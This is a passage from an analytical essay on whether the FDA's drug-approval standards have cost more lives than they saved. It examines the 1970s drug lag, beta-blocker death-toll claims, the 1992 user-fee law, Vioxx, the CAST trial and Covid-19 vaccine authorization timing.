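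The FDA first denied that there was a problem, telling Nelson's subcommittee that Americans could get treatment as safe and effective as any in the world for every condition that drugs could treat. In 1974 Richard Crout, the head of its drug bureau, withdrew that statement. He said that some of the drugs Americans lacked offered gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience, and that any lag in important drugs was an inevitable result of American standards.

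Some of the lag came from individual FDA reviewers. FDA staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block heart drugs distrusted what companies told him and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. Managers then reassigned some reviewers, and approvals resumed. In September 1974 Wardell told Congress that the FDA had improved markedly.

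In 1980 the General Accounting Office compared drug approval times in the United States with those in five foreign countries and found that four were still 6 to 18 months faster. The report's title described the FDA's process as delaying "important new drugs", but the report did not try to count deaths.

*Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* argues that slower approval did not give Americans safer drugs, because companies later withdrew about 3 percent of approved drugs for safety reasons in the United States, 3 percent in Spain and 4 percent in Britain. But these rates cover only approved drugs, and Britain and Spain approved more of them, so even at the same rate their patients were exposed to a larger number of dangerous drugs. The rates also don't measure how many people took a drug before anyone noticed the danger.

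### Gieringer's balance

Dale Gieringer made the best-known attempt to count both the deaths that slow drug approval caused and the deaths it prevented. He first estimated how far new drugs had reduced American death rates between 1950 and 1977. He combined mortality statistics with experts' guesses for high blood pressure, stroke, tuberculosis, pneumonia and several other conditions, and estimated that by the end of the period new drugs were preventing 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people.

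He then supposed that every drug had come a year later. Each year's death rate would be higher by one year's improvement, so over a decade the cost would be:

(50 to 102) ÷ 27 years × 10 years × 2,000 groups of 100,000 people ≈ 37,000 to 76,000 deaths

Gieringer lowered the bottom of this range to 32,000 by leaving out tuberculosis, whose main drugs date from the 1940s. Important drugs took 8 to 19 months to approve when he wrote, several years before a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees to speed up reviews. He estimated that an 8-month delay would cause 21,000 to 51,000 deaths a decade, and a 19-month delay 51,000 to 120,000.

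To estimate the harm that American regulation had prevented, he collected drug disasters from around the world, including every one since 1950 with at least 100 deaths or disabling injuries. By far the largest three involved thalidomide; concentrated asthma inhalers, which killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere in the 1960s; and the diarrhoea drug clioquinol, which left thousands of Japanese patients crippled or blind. He calculated that if the United States had suffered at the rate of other developed countries, it would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries over 30 years. He rounded this up generously to 5,000 casualties a decade, or 10,000 at worst.

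Gieringer's accounting favours the FDA in some ways, so it doesn't by itself explain the large gap between his two totals. He counted injuries among the harms the FDA prevented but only deaths among the harms from delay, and he left out drugs that were never developed. But his count of deaths from delay has a problem, which he acknowledges. Most of the drugs behind the fall in mortality came out before 1962, when approval was quick, so the FDA of the 1970s had not delayed them. He estimated how many people a delay would kill if later drugs were as good as antibiotics and the first blood-pressure pills, rather than counting actual victims.

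His own figures also show how slowly patients benefit from drugs already on sale. In the early 1960s only 11.9 percent of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control, although doctors had been prescribing drugs for it since the 1950s. After a national education campaign in the early 1970s, the proportion reached 45 percent or more. Earlier approval would not necessarily have led to an earlier campaign.

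Gieringer also used different baselines for the two sides of his comparison. He counted deaths from delay over the whole time that the FDA took to decide, as if the alternative were no review, but he estimated the disasters prevented by comparing the FDA with foreign regulators, who also reviewed drugs. This mismatch may have made little difference in the late 1970s, because the General Accounting Office's gap of 6 to 18 months is close to his 8 to 19. It matters more for 1985, when the FDA was faster. His list of disasters also leaves out deaths that nobody traced to a drug, including any from useless drugs.

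His range of tens of thousands of deaths a decade is plausible for a period with several major new drugs and a long delay. To know whether the 1960s and 1970s were such a period, we have to look at particular drugs.

### The beta-blocker claim, step by step

Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen. Williams repeats the claim that as many as 100,000 Americans died waiting for them, and writes that the FDA approved "the first such drug" in 1981.

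The United States had beta-blockers before 1981. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, by Gieringer's date, three years after Britain did. It allowed only a few uses at first, but by the end of the 1970s the approved uses included high blood pressure and angina. Metoprolol followed in 1978 and nadolol in 1979. In November 1981, the FDA approved timolol for a new use, preventing second heart attacks.

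Two trials measured deaths, rather than a surrogate endpoint, and found that beta blockers reduced them among people who had survived a heart attack. In the Norwegian timolol trial, published in April 1981, 1,884 survivors took timolol or a placebo, and 98 people died in the timolol group compared with 152 in the placebo group. In October 1981 the US government stopped its Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT) nine months early because propranolol was saving lives. Of the 3,837 patients, 7.2 percent of those on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8 percent of those on placebo.

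Wardell dated the first evidence for beta-blockers to 1974, and Gieringer used that date to calculate a seven-year delay. That year Swedish doctors reported on alprenolol in 230 patients, with seven deaths in the treated group and 14 in the other. This was promising, but shifting a handful of deaths between the groups would have erased the difference. In 1975 a trial of practolol with about 3,000 patients also found fewer deaths, but by then practolol had been linked to serious side effects. As late as 1980 a trial of propranolol in 720 patients found no benefit. A careful doctor in 1976 could reasonably have thought that beta-blockers probably helped and still have waited for proof.

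The estimated death toll depends on the starting date chosen. Gieringer, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report from the week of the approval, reports that the FDA expected timolol to save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, well below the 17,000 in popular accounts.

| When the clock starts | Delay until November 1981 | Deaths at 6,500 to 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Timolol trial published, April 1981 | 7 months | 3,800 to 5,800 |
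| Practolol trial published, 1975 | about 6 years | 39,000 to 60,000 |
| First alprenolol results, 1974 | about 7 years | 45,500 to 70,000 |

None of these figures reaches 100,000, a number that was circulating before the FDA approved timolol. On 2 November 1981, the *Wall Street Journal* published an editorial headed "100,000 Killed", and the FDA commissioner, Arthur Hayes, replied with a letter to the paper.

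The rule caused some of the seven-month delay in 1981, but the earlier years of delay are harder to attribute to the FDA. Williams says that the agency stopped approving new beta-blockers because some had caused cancer in animals. That moratorium kept useful alternatives from patients who could not tolerate propranolol, including some with asthma. It may also have discouraged companies from running large American trials sooner, which would have delayed proof that the drugs helped heart attack patients. But that proof came from trials in Norway and the United States that needed thousands of patients and years of follow-up. Those trials were necessary whatever the FDA did, unless doctors were to treat every heart attack patient based on the 1974 results.

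Doctors could already prescribe propranolol off-label after a heart attack. Gieringer concedes this in a footnote but says that doctors are usually reluctant to do so. He is probably right, and fewer doctors adopt a use that a company cannot advertise. Even so, the claim of 100,000 deaths requires hundreds of thousands of patients whose doctors would have prescribed timolol on the evidence of 1974 but would not prescribe propranolol on the same evidence.

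Approval also did not lead to rapid uptake. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reported in 1997 that only 21 percent of eligible elderly patients in New Jersey received a beta-blocker after a heart attack between 1987 and 1992. If uptake had been that low throughout the seven-year delay, the estimate of 45,500 to 70,000 deaths would fall to about 9,600 to 14,700, assuming that the FDA's annual estimate was for full use. This is only a rough guide, because younger patients may have received the drugs more often.

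Practolol shows some of the harm the rule prevented. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* quotes Wardell's 1978 estimate that the drug could save 10,000 American lives a year. But in Britain, where doctors had been prescribing it since the early 1970s, some patients developed damaged eyes, severe skin reactions and a thickening of the abdominal lining that could block the gut. These effects became apparent only after 250,000 patient-years of use. From 1975 the manufacturer restricted the drug to hospitals. Gieringer lists about 1,000 claims for injury, 100 of them severe.

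No American company had asked the FDA to approve practolol, so the agency cannot take credit for spotting the danger. Delay still spared Americans the injuries, much as it had with thalidomide. Wardell's figure makes most sense as an estimate for beta-blockers in general, because by 1978 no regulator would have put practolol into wide use. The injuries were also far fewer than the deaths that an effective beta-blocker could have prevented. Practolol's injuries are a reason to lower the estimated death toll from delay somewhat, and to doubt that the first promising drug would have been the right one to approve quickly.

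The defensible estimate is a seven-month delay after good evidence appeared, causing up to about 5,800 deaths and probably far fewer, since propranolol was in every pharmacy. The number could be larger if the moratorium held back the decisive trials, but the usual calculation doesn't test that and instead treats the date of the first small study as the date of proof.

The FDA kept effective drugs from Americans longer than several other countries did, and some people almost certainly died as a result. The best evidence against the agency is the freeze on heart drugs from 1968 to 1972, because the agency's own staff blamed one official's attitude and approvals resumed once managers intervened. Nobody has shown whether the 1962 law as a whole killed more people than it saved. Peltzman did not count deaths, Gieringer applied a hypothetical delay that most of the drugs he studied had not faced,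 and neither could say how many patients had been dying because they took ineffective drugs instead of better treatments.

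## What happened when drug approval was made faster?

Congress tried to shorten the FDA's reviews with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies began paying the agency a fee for each application. In return, the FDA agreed to finish 90 percent of its reviews within six months for drugs that looked like a real advance and within 12 months (later 10) for the rest. The agency can meet a deadline without approving the drug, by refusing it or telling the company what the application lacks.

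Congress has to renew the user-fee law every five years, so the FDA could lose the fees if companies became unhappy with its speed. By 2006 fees made up 42.5 percent of the budget of the FDA's drug centre, according to the National Academies. Olson, in *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*, attributes a 50 percent increase in the speed of reviews to this dependence on industry.

Approval times fell from about 24 months in the early 1990s to about 14 in 2002. They were already falling before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attribute about two-thirds of the drop, or six to seven months, to the law. Most of that reduction came in the law's first five years.

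### What the speed was worth

In 2008, Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and two colleagues published the main attempt to weigh the benefits of faster approval against the harm. They estimated how much earlier the law had brought drugs to market, and how much the extra months of sales added to companies' profits and to consumer surplus, the measure Peltzman had used for buyers' gains. The consumer surplus estimate depended on an assumption about how much of a drug's value the company captures in its price. They estimated the combined gains at $14 billion to $31 billion, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years if a year of life is valued at $100,000.

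To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted in the law's first decade and later withdrew for safety reasons. They attributed all the harm from those drugs to the law, which gave an extreme upper limit of 56,000 life-years lost.

The life-years on the benefit side were converted from dollars. Nobody measured whether patients lived longer, so the estimate shares the weakness of Peltzman's, which is that it treats a drug's sales as evidence of its worth. The upper limit on harm leaves out deaths from dangerous or useless drugs that stayed on the market, so the true harm could be higher. Philipson and Sun later put the benefit at $18 billion to $31 billion and the harm at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, which makes the lowest benefit only slightly larger than the highest harm.

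HIV drugs provide better evidence that faster approval can save lives. The FDA approved indinavir, one of the first protease inhibitors, in 42 days in March 1996. Patients were desperate for these drugs. Doctors combined them with older ones, and American deaths from HIV fell from 43,115 in 1995 to 16,516 in 1997. Some of the fall came before the new combinations were widely used, but delaying all protease inhibitors by a year would probably have killed more than 10,000 people. The FDA had approved indinavir based on surrogate endpoints (the amount of virus and the number of immune cells in the blood) while large trials that measured illness and death were still running. Those trials confirmed the benefit in 1997.

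The user-fee law deserves only part of the credit. *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, by Grabowski and Wang, describes how the FDA had already put AIDS drugs on a fast track. In 1988 it set up a quicker development process for life-threatening diseases with no good treatment. In 1992 it added accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit.

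### Did the deadlines let more bad drugs through?

In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked for signs that deadlines were pushing FDA reviewers into approving drugs too early. If so, they reasoned, drugs approved in the last weeks before a deadline should have more safety problems later. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons and new black-box warnings, the most serious warnings the FDA puts on a label. They reported these problems for 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline and 3 percent of the others. According to *News Briefs*, the first group included Vioxx and three other drugs that companies later withdrew.

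The FDA said that it could not replicate the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official in the agency's drug centre, objected that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. But fewer than a third of the drugs in the sample fell into the near-deadline group, so the two sides were probably sorting the drugs differently.

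Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings and said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports that, after his corrections, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 12 and 6 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. The finding therefore depends heavily on the kind of record-keeping the two sides disputed.

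A longer study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems. They suggested that deadlines disrupt the last stage of a review, when officials should be settling the label's wording and planning how to manage the risks. They also linked the safety problems to tens of thousands of extra hospitalisations, adverse reactions and deaths, but allowed that the deadlines might still do more good than harm. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reanalysed the question with what they considered clean data and better controls, and found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also answered the 2008 paper, so he had a stake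 in the result, but he had been right about some of the errors in the earlier data.

The cause of even a solid link would be uncertain. Reviewers may take longer over drugs with worrying side effects and so approve them close to the deadline. In that case, a later deadline would only have delayed the same approvals.

Mary Olson measured harm to patients more directly, by counting the serious reactions that doctors and patients reported to the FDA in the two years after a drug's approval. AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions* summarises her 2008 study, which the agency helped to fund. The study covered 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, with 96,751 reports of serious reactions, including 17,797 deaths. A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12 percent more serious reactions and 11 percent more deaths. By that estimate, reviewing all 310 drugs for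 10 months longer would have meant roughly 1,800 fewer reported deaths. The true number could be much higher, because reporting is voluntary and doctors miss many reactions, or lower, because some of the patients would have died of their disease anyway.

Grabowski and Wang used the same kind of reports for drugs introduced from 1992 to 2002 and found no association between review time and harm. They controlled for each drug's novelty and its launch lag, the number of months it had been on sale abroad before its US launch. Drugs with a shorter launch lag had a larger number of serious reactions in the United States. This would be expected if regulators learn from patients elsewhere, as Americans did with thalidomide.

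Grabowski and Wang may have missed part of the effect Olson was looking for because they held the launch lag constant. Faster review shortens the lag, and a shorter lag goes with more harm. The two studies are compatible if American patients in the 1990s lost some of the protection of getting drugs after other countries, while reviewers kept reading the evidence as carefully as before. Grabowski and Wang also note that companies had been enrolling more patients in trials, which should have made new drugs safer over the same years.

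Studies of withdrawals and warnings have reached different results. Grabowski and Wang report that Berndt and colleagues found no change after 1992 in the proportion of drugs withdrawn. Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014) discusses a study by Cassie Frank and colleagues that compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Within 16 years of approval, about 27% of the later drugs had acquired a black-box warning or been withdrawn, compared with 21% of the earlier ones. More warnings could mean that the later drugs were worse or that the agency had become quicker to issue warnings.

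### Vioxx

Critics of fast approval most often cite the painkiller Vioxx. Merck began selling it in May 1999, after a six-month priority review, as less likely than older painkillers to cause stomach bleeding. A trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, which ended in 2000, confirmed that advantage but also found more heart attacks, in 0.4 percent of patients on Vioxx and 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen must be protecting the heart. In 2004 a trial against a placebo found 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients on Vioxx and 26 among those on the placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug.

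David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues measured the extra risk in the records of a large California health insurer, then multiplied it by the number of American prescriptions. They estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. Graham told a Senate committee in November 2004 that 30 to 40 percent of such patients probably died, which implies roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.

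If that is right, Philipson's upper limit on harm is far too low. Even if each victim lost only five years of life, 26,000 deaths would mean 130,000 life-years lost to one drug, more than twice his limit for all the withdrawn drugs together. Graham's figure is uncertain because it extends an observed risk to millions of patients with different doses and different heart health, but it would have to be several times too high for Philipson's limit to hold.

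Four more months of review would have done little to prevent these deaths, because the trials in Merck's application were too small and short to reveal the danger. A two-year review, which was normal in 1991, might well have stopped Vioxx, though largely by luck. It would have ended in late 2000, after the results of the naproxen comparison came out.

But the FDA had those results in 2000 and left Vioxx on the market, adding a warning about heart risks only in 2002. Most of the deaths probably came after the evidence of danger, and acting on it sooner would have prevented them without delaying any drug's approval. The user-fee law may have contributed to the slow response, because the early fees paid for reviewing new drugs but not for monitoring approved ones. The National Academies found that the growth in FDA staff had gone largely into shortening reviews. In 2007 Congress gave the agency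 power to order safety studies and label changes after approval.

### The drugs that steadied the heart

The strongest counterexample to the graveyard argument began before the user-fee law. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. In the mid-1980s the FDA approved encainide and flecainide, which suppress those beats, as treatments for abnormal heart rhythms. Doctors also gave the drugs to heart attack survivors whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms, reasonably assuming that a steadier heartbeat would help them live longer.

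The US government paid for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing the extra beats would reduce sudden deaths (*Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo*, 1991). Twenty-seven centres began assigning patients in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Every patient first took the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats (the surrogate endpoint) subsided were then assigned at random to a drug or a placebo.

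They stopped both drugs in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count after an average of 10 months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs killed about one in 21 patients who took them. The researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 others.

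Like deaths from delay, the deaths caused by approving these drugs would have been very hard for doctors to notice. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports that fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups. The only sign of harm was extra deaths among people with heart disease, and doctors already expected some of these patients to die.

The journalist Thomas Moore estimated in *Deadly Medicine* (1995) that this family of drugs killed more than 50,000 Americans. At the trial's death rates, 100,000 patients taking the drugs for 10 months would suffer about 4,800 extra deaths, so Moore's figure requires about a million such courses of treatment in patients like those in the trial. That is a lot for encainide and flecainide alone, and the figure becomes more plausible only if similar, older drugs were as dangerous. A toll in the thousands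 or low tens of thousands is a safer estimate.

The user-fee law cannot have caused these deaths, since the FDA approved the drugs under the old system. A stricter standard of proof, requiring evidence of improved survival, would have saved lives by keeping the drugs from these patients at least until trial results were available.

CAST also complicates the argument that the FDA should have approved beta-blockers on the first hopeful results. In the early 1980s, cardiologists had two treatments for protecting heart attack survivors that made sense in theory. Beta-blockers turned out to cut deaths, but the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats more than doubled them. Anyone who argues for earlier approval has to explain how the FDA would have known which of the two to trust.

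### How strict should the standard be?

How strict approval should be depends on the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo would accept a 27.9 percent chance of approving a useless drug for pancreatic cancer but only 1.2 percent for prostate cancer. They base the harm of rejecting a good drug on how much death and disability the disease causes, using a national study of the burden of disease in 2010. The harm of approving a useless drug comes mainly from its side effects. They choose the threshold with the lowest expected total harm. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat published the journal version in 2019 as *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*

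An invented example shows why the results differ. A trial of fixed size tests a drug that has a 50% chance of working. If the drug is useless and the FDA approves it, 2,000 people die. If it works and the FDA rejects it, 20,000 people die if the disease is deadly and 200 if it is mild. The same trial can use any of three thresholds.

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that a good drug fails | Expected deaths, deadly disease | Expected deaths, mild disease |
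|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 1,810 | 28 |
| 2.5% (the usual standard) | 10% | 1,025 | 35 |
| 18% | 1% | 280 | 181 |

For the deadly disease, the usual standard results in 0.5 × 0.025 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 20,000 = 1,025 deaths. Relaxing it to 18 percent avoids about 750 of them. For the mild disease, the stricter threshold is best, but it saves only seven more lives than the usual one.

The case for a looser standard is therefore strongest for deadly diseases, but it depends on the assumptions. If only one drug in five worked, the best threshold for the deadly disease would fall from 18 percent to about 9. If bad drugs killed as many people as good ones saved, the threshold would be about 5 percent even if half of all drugs worked. This can happen, as in CAST, where the drugs more than doubled the death rate of patients with a deadly condition. A threshold that assumes ordinary side effects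 will be too loose for drugs that act on the heart. Companies would also submit more doubtful drugs if a useless one had a better than one in four chance of approval, and the odds that a new drug works would fall.

The FDA has moved slightly towards this kind of reasoning. In January 2026 it issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence to estimate how likely a drug is to work. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes with disappointment that the first approach the guidance gives for designing a trial is to calibrate it to the type I error rate. A company that follows this approach can use earlier evidence, but must still keep the chance of passing a useless drug near the conventional 2.5 percent, whatever the disease.

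### Cancer trials that take too long

Companies never seek approval for some drugs because the trials would take too long for the drugs to be profitable. A company usually files a patent before it starts testing on people, and the 20-year term keeps running during the trials. A trial of a drug for late-stage cancer can show that it extends life in a few years, since most patients in the trial die soon. A drug that prevents cancer, or treats it early, may need a decade or more of follow-up, which leaves much less time to sell it without competition.

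Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* that private cancer research tilts towards late-stage disease. They attribute this to the fixed patent term and to corporate short-termism, the undervaluing of distant profits. Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds* reports that they estimated the loss at 890,000 life-years among people diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone. About 1.3 million Americans were diagnosed that year, so the estimated loss averages roughly eight months of life each.

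That is the most careful estimate of lost drugs in this literature, but it is an extrapolation. The FDA has long accepted changes in the blood as evidence that a treatment for leukaemia or another blood cancer works, so trials are shorter and companies run more of them. Budish and colleagues used these cancers to predict how much research other cancers would attract if their trials were equally short, and how many life-years that research would add. Solid tumours may be harder to treat, so extra research on them may add fewer life-years.

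The FDA is only partly responsible for this loss. Without the agency, doctors and insurers would still want to know whether a preventive drug prevents cancer, and finding out would still take years. The loss occurs because the patent keeps running during those years. The American Economic Association's *Long clinical trials may skew the research agenda for drug companies* likewise describes the problem as one of limited patent duration and short-term thinking. Congress could address it, without lowering the standard of proof, by giving companies a fixed period of protection starting at approval. Accepting surrogate endpoints would shorten the trials, but CAST shows the danger of doing so before anyone has checked that the surrogate predicts survival.

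### The FDA and Europe now

The United States stopped trailing Europe in drug approval long ago. Grabowski and Wang wrote in the 2000s that the drug lag had reversed, with many commercially important drugs reaching Americans first or at the same time as people elsewhere. Nicholas Downing and colleagues later compared drugs approved from 2011 to 2015 and found a median review time of 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the European Medicines Agency. The gap is wider for cancer drugs. Mark Lythgoe and colleagues found that the FDA was first to approve 85 of the 89 cancer drugs that both agencies approved in the 2010s, and that the median delay in Europe was 241 days. Companies often apply in the United States first because drug prices are higher there, so the FDA's speed doesn't account for all of the lead.

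Critics of the FDA's slowness therefore can no longer point to patients in London or Stockholm who already have a drug Americans are waiting for, as Wardell could in the 1970s. They have to compare the FDA with a faster system that no large country runs. Americans are also now more often the first to experience a new drug's rare side effects.

Accelerated approval has a mixed record. The leukaemia drug Gleevec, which the FDA approved in 2001 after about ten weeks, turned a fatal disease into one that most patients survive for many years. The surrogate endpoint correctly predicted that the drug would help. In 2024 Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 accelerated approvals for cancer that were more than five years old. Later trials had confirmed that the drug helped patients live longer or better in 20 cases (43 percent), but the FDA had converted 63 percent to full approval. Although some of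 the unconfirmed drugs may help people in ways that the trials missed, patients paid for them and put up with their side effects in the meantime. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, got accelerated approval in 2011. In 2019 a large trial failed to confirm any benefit, but the FDA did not force the drug off the market until 2023.

The FDA tried to speed up approval further in June 2025, when it announced a new priority voucher and promised recipients a decision in one or two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. It named the first nine recipients in October. The criteria include affordability and manufacturing in the United States, neither of which indicates how urgently patients need a drug. The government also cut about 3,500 FDA jobs in 2025, which could slow the agency's other work, although its drug centre still approved 46 new drugs that year, compared with 50 in 2024.

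Early in 2026 the FDA's leaders said that the agency would by default require one main trial with supporting evidence, instead of two main trials. Congress had allowed this since 1997, and the FDA already accepted single trials for many cancers and rare diseases, but the change is large for common diseases. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing each trial, one in 1,600 useless drugs would pass two trials, and one in 40 would pass a single trial. A good drug with a 90 percent chance of passing each trial would fail 10 percent of the time with one trial and 19 percent of the time with two. In the invented example above, requiring only one trial is worthwhile for the deadly disease and probably a mistake for the mild one, but the new default covers both. No one can measure the effect of the vouchers yet. Olson's method needs two years of reports after approval, so comparable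 figures for the earliest voucher drugs cannot exist before the end of 2027.

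## Did caution cost lives in the Covid-19 pandemic?

In late 2020 the FDA had to judge new vaccines while Covid-19 was killing thousands of Americans every week. It used emergency use authorization, a faster route than the reviews that Congress had reformed with the user-fee law. This lets the agency allow an unapproved product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may work and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA authorized its first Covid-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

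| Date | Event | Time since last event | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the sequence | – | – |
| 23 April | First doses in a trial | 15 weeks | Designing, making and testing candidates in the laboratory |
| 27 July | Phase III begins | 14 weeks | Early trials to choose a candidate and a dose |
| 9 November | Companies announce more than 90% efficacy | 15 weeks | Enrolling 43,538 people and waiting for some to fall ill |
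| 20 November | Application to the FDA | 11 days | Mainly an FDA rule on safety follow-up |
| 11 December | Authorization | 3 weeks | FDA review |

FDA rules clearly account for the last 32 days, about a tenth of the total. They also shaped the earlier stages, because the agency required a large trial before it would consider a vaccine for millions of healthy people.

Some critics blame regulation for nearly the whole year, because the American company Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine by 13 January. The first trial dose followed on 16 March. But nobody knew in January which designs would work. The German company CureVac used the same mRNA technology as Moderna and Pfizer, and in June 2021 it reported that its vaccine had prevented only about 48 percent of cases, below the FDA's minimum of 50 percent. There was also almost no vaccine to distribute in early 2020, because factories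 had yet to make it in quantity.

### The weeks of review

In October 2020 the FDA told companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the final dose before applying for emergency authorization. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) gives two reasons: side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, and a shorter follow-up might not show that protection fades quickly. The guidance made authorization before the November election unlikely, and the White House had held it up, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020).

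The result may also have come a little late. Pfizer had planned a first look at the data after 32 Covid cases, but the FDA urged it to wait for more. While they agreed on a new plan, Pfizer stored participants' swabs without testing them, Science reported that November. By the time it had tested them, there were 94 cases. President Trump accused the company and the FDA of holding back the news until after the election, but Science found no evidence for this.

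The accusation returned in a different form in 2025, when the House Judiciary Committee (2025) wrote that, according to the drug company GSK, a former Pfizer scientist had described senior colleagues deliberately slowing the testing. Aboulenein and Erman reported for Reuters that the scientist has said his comments were misinterpreted. If the allegation were true, Pfizer would be to blame for that part of the delay. In any case, Pfizer could not have applied before the third week of November without breaking the two-month rule.

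The wait did hold back doses that had already been made. Pfizer had started production before it knew whether the vaccine worked, and it expected to make up to 50 million doses worldwide by the end of 2020, enough for 25 million people (Pfizer, 2020). Pfizer and BioNTech promised to have doses ready to ship "within hours" of authorization, according to Healio's *Pfizer, BioNTech submit to FDA, say vaccine will be ready 'within hours'* (2020). Health workers and nursing home residents were first in line.

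*The FDA's Invisible Graveyard During the Pandemic*, a student newspaper column by Ceonzo, cites an estimate by the mathematician Claus Kadelka that vaccinating nursing homes earlier would have saved 6,000 to 10,000 lives. The estimate is plausible. About 5,000 residents a week were dying of Covid in December 2020, so if early vaccination had prevented 60 percent of those deaths, starting two or three weeks sooner would have saved about 6,000 to 9,000 lives.

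Whether the delay also killed people further back in the queue depends on how quickly the rollout could catch up. By 30 December the government had distributed about 12 million doses, but fewer than 3 million people had received one. Clinics and pharmacies were still learning how to run the vaccinations, and an earlier start would have helped them. By March states were using about four-fifths of the doses they received, and supply had become the main limit. Earlier authorization would not have sped up production, so much of its advantage would have disappeared by then.

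Britain authorized the vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States, so at least some of the American wait was avoidable. Americans gained a little from going second. Two British recipients with a history of severe allergies had dangerous reactions, and the FDA warned clinics in its instructions to be ready for such reactions.

Supporters of the longer review also argued that it protected public trust. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September, amid fears that approval would be politically driven, then recovered to 60 percent in November. Ceonzo replies that millions refused the vaccine anyway. But even more might have refused it after a rushed review.

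Ceonzo also claims that the FDA's delay in authorizing Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral pill, probably cost thousands of lives. Pfizer announced strong results on 5 November 2021, and the FDA authorized the drug on 22 December. Only 65,000 courses were available. In the trial's first results, 1.8 percent of high-risk patients on placebo died and nobody on the drug did. Even if every course had gone to such a patient, Paxlovid would have prevented about 1,200 deaths. Many courses would have gone to vaccinated people at lower risk, so the delay probably cost hundreds of lives.

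### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them, so they don't have to wait for people to catch the disease and need far fewer participants. In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed testing Covid vaccines this way. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part, but no American trial went ahead in 2020. Opponents objected that doctors had no reliable treatment if a volunteer became seriously ill.

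Britain ran the first Covid-19 challenge trial. Its government announced funding in October 2020, and researchers infected the first volunteers in March 2021. They were looking for a suitable dose of virus and did not test a vaccine. About half of the 36 young adults became infected, and none became seriously ill. If an American team had started in April 2020 and worked at the same pace, it would have begun infecting people in September and would still have had to test the vaccines. The ordinary vaccine trial produced its result in early November, helped by an epidemic so large that cases among participants rose from one or two a day to ten or more.

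A crash trial programme might have shown by August that a vaccine protected healthy young people. For an earlier rollout, the FDA would have had to authorize the vaccine, with much less evidence on side effects, for elderly people, who could not safely have joined such a trial. Few doses would have been available either way.

Challenge trials might have been more useful for stretching the vaccine supply. Researchers could have compared full doses with half doses, or one injection with two, in a few hundred people. If half a dose had worked nearly as well, the same factories could have protected twice as many people during the winter. Missing this chance may have done more harm than any delay to the first result, but it is hard to blame on a formal ban, since the leading American developers chose ordinary trials.

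### The tests that laboratories could not use

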